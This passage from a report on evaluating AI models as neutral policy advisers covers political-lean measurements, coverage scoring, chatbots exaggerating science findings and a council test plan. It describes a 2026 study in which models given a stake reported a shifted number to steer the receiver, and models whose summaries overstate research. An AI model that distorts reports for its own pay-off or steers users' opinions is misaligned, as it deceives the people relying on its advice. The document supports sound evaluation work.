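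This is decent evidence that the lean has an identifiable cause inside two of the models. The push isn't yet a practical remedy, because at its strongest it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. At half that strength, it moved the replies in the same direction and left 96% of them readable.

### Why withholding a verdict isn't brokering

Sonnet and Muse show fairly low levels of both kinds of influence in the policy results, so they look like the most promising brokers. But a score near zero only means that a reply favoured neither of two statements, so a vague reply could get the same score as an excellent list of six policies with their costs.

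The test can't reward that list, because every question has just two sides. On student debt, a broker might add forgiveness for people whose colleges defrauded them, income-based repayments, or lower fees for future students. A model that mentioned none of these could still score a perfect zero, so the test wouldn't detect a missing option, which was the flaw in the coastal town's list.

Sonnet's replies on student debt and drug prices opened with an offer to test the user's view but then gave the strongest case for the side the user already held. That helps someone preparing for a debate, but a councillor who hasn't decided also needs the alternatives.

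Both models reached zero, but they differed when forced to choose on policy. Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. Yet Muse stated no view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies. A human broker who keeps firm private opinions out of the briefing is doing the job properly, even if one could call this concealment. The opinions matter only if they affect the briefing, and Muse's own influence on policy questions was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

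### How far to trust the results

Two AI judges did all the scoring, and 97.7% of their scores were within a point of each other, but nobody compared these scores with human ratings. The judges came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also made two of the models being tested, although the judges weren't told which model had written each reply.

People may notice things that AI judges miss. In an article for Stanford's business school, Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many models could give a more neutral answer when prompted, and users trusted it more. Those models are now old, and rating single answers isn't the same as comparing pairs. Even so, a developer whose model gets 99% from an AI grader should want to know whether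 voters from both parties agree.

The forced choice creates another difficulty, because a model that has to pick a side may not have a settled opinion. The researchers dropped only the 13 cases out of 1,320 in which a model's choices split evenly, so they counted even a weak preference as the model's own side.

The set-up was also simpler than most real use. Each kind of prompt had a single English template, and every conversation ended after one reply. The user always leaned one way, so the test didn't cover councillors who ask with an open mind. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and their only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Anthropic had found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness, so Sonnet might behave differently in the consumer app, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, might differ again.

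Finally, no human users took part. The experiment shows that the text leans, but it can't show that anyone's opinion moved.

### Measuring whether an answer covers the reasonable views

A broker's answer also has to be complete, and existing scores barely measure this. Anthropic's 2025 test recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. But a persuasive essay doesn't have to acknowledge opposing views, and an essay can mention one without surveying the debate. OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring completeness because it penalizes uneven coverage, though it combines this with four other faults.

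No answer can include every perspective, as Fisher and colleagues point out, and one that tries to may add irrelevant material. A tester therefore has to decide which views and options an answer should include.

One workable measure would compare the options an assistant mentions with a list compiled by people. Before anyone sees the assistant's answer, a builder, a doctor, a tenant and a gas engineer could each write down what a council might do about stoves, and someone could merge their lists. Coverage would be the share of the merged list that the assistant mentions. If it mentions six of eight options, coverage is 75%.

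The percentage alone can mislead. An answer that gives five options, including extractor hoods, is better than one that gives six without them if many councillors would choose hoods and nobody would choose the three options missing from the shorter answer. For each omission, the tester should ask whether including the option would have changed anyone's decision. The tester should also check how much space each option gets, since an assistant can mention hoods in half a sentence after three paragraphs on the ban.

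### Measuring whether summaries overstate the research

Councillors also ask assistants to summarize studies, which is work a science arbiter might do. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a test that Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published in 2025. Over a year, they collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Six models systematically exaggerated the claims in the originals, and the highest rate of inaccurate conclusions was 73%.

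The changes were often small. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective". The present tense extends the result from one group of patients to everyone, dropping a limit the researchers had stated. In advice to a council, a finding about gas stoves in small, badly ventilated flats could become a finding about gas stoves in general.

Chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human writers to make broad generalizations about the same texts. Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies made them nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize, so anyone who relies on a standing instruction has reason to test its effect.

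Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientific writing, which often does so itself, or from human raters during training who preferred answers that sounded widely useful. They recommend asking for indirect reports in the past tense and, for programmers, using a setting that makes the wording less random. Claude had the best record on generalizations.

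These percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants, because OpenAI and DeepSeek have since replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their sample did worse overall than the older ones, so later releases may not have fixed the problem. The method is easy to repeat. A tester needs a few dozen papers, the model's summaries of them, and a reader to mark every place where a summary claims more than the paper does.

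### Measuring whether advice changes minds

A lean in the text matters less if readers ignore it. Pradhan and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether they do. In an experiment published in 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. But a 2026 study by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that ordinary conversation with a model not set up to persuade can have an effect too small to detect.

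Small effects could still add up if millions of people consult the same assistant for years, and Pradhan and colleagues worry that opinion would gradually converge on whatever the assistant favours. This is plausible, but their single-reply experiment can't test it.

They want models to disclose when their own position is shaping the advice. Disclosure would let users and auditors see that influence, but it may not protect anyone from it. In another 2026 study they cite, warning labels changed what people thought of a flattering AI without reliably reducing its influence on them.

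A label might help more if it showed readers in which direction to correct. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a stake in the user's decision. The model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to act on the true number. The model's pay-off was highest if the receiver chose a number slightly above the true one. Most models reported the true number plus that gap. If the true number was 0.50 and the model's pay-off was highest at 0.62, it typically reported 0.62. Telling models to maximize their pay-off, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

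A receiver who knows about the 0.12 can subtract it and recover the truth, but a customer of the gas supplier's assistant can't see its instructions and so doesn't know there is anything to subtract. Policy advice rarely comes as a single number, so even a well-informed reader would find it much harder to correct.

People may also change their minds because the advice has informed them. Someone who learns about extractor hoods, for example, may sensibly stop supporting a ban. A trial can distinguish informing from steering by asking people about their priorities before they get the advice. If the advice informs them, those who care most about children's lungs and those who care most about cost should often end up preferring different options. If both groups move towards the side that the model picks when forced to choose, the advice is probably steering them.

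### A test plan for a council

A council could combine these methods before relying on an assistant:

1. **Choose real questions.** Take about 50 decisions the council has faced or expects to face. Ask people with different interests to list the options for each before they see any answers.
2. **Find the model's own side.** For pairs of leading options, force a choice several times and record how strong and how stable the preference is.
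3. **Vary the user.** Ask for advice as someone who favours each option and as someone with no view. Use several wordings, follow-up questions and the exact instructions that the council's assistant will have. Calculate own influence and ask influence. Both should be near zero for a broker, whereas a request for a speech should produce high ask influence.
4. **Score coverage.** Compare each answer with the list from the first step, and look hardest at omissions that would change someone's choice.
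5. **Check the summaries.** Give the assistant studies that the council has used, and mark every claim that is broader or more certain than the original.
6. **Check the graders.** Have people from different parties score a sample of the answers without seeing the AI judge's scores.
7. **Run a trial with people.** Randomly give residents the assistant's answer, a list of options written by staff, or neither. Ask for their priorities beforehand, and for their preferred option before and after. With about 400 people in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.
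8. **Repeat the cheap steps after every update.** A new model or a change to the instructions can alter the results, and the first six steps need no new volunteers beyond a few graders.
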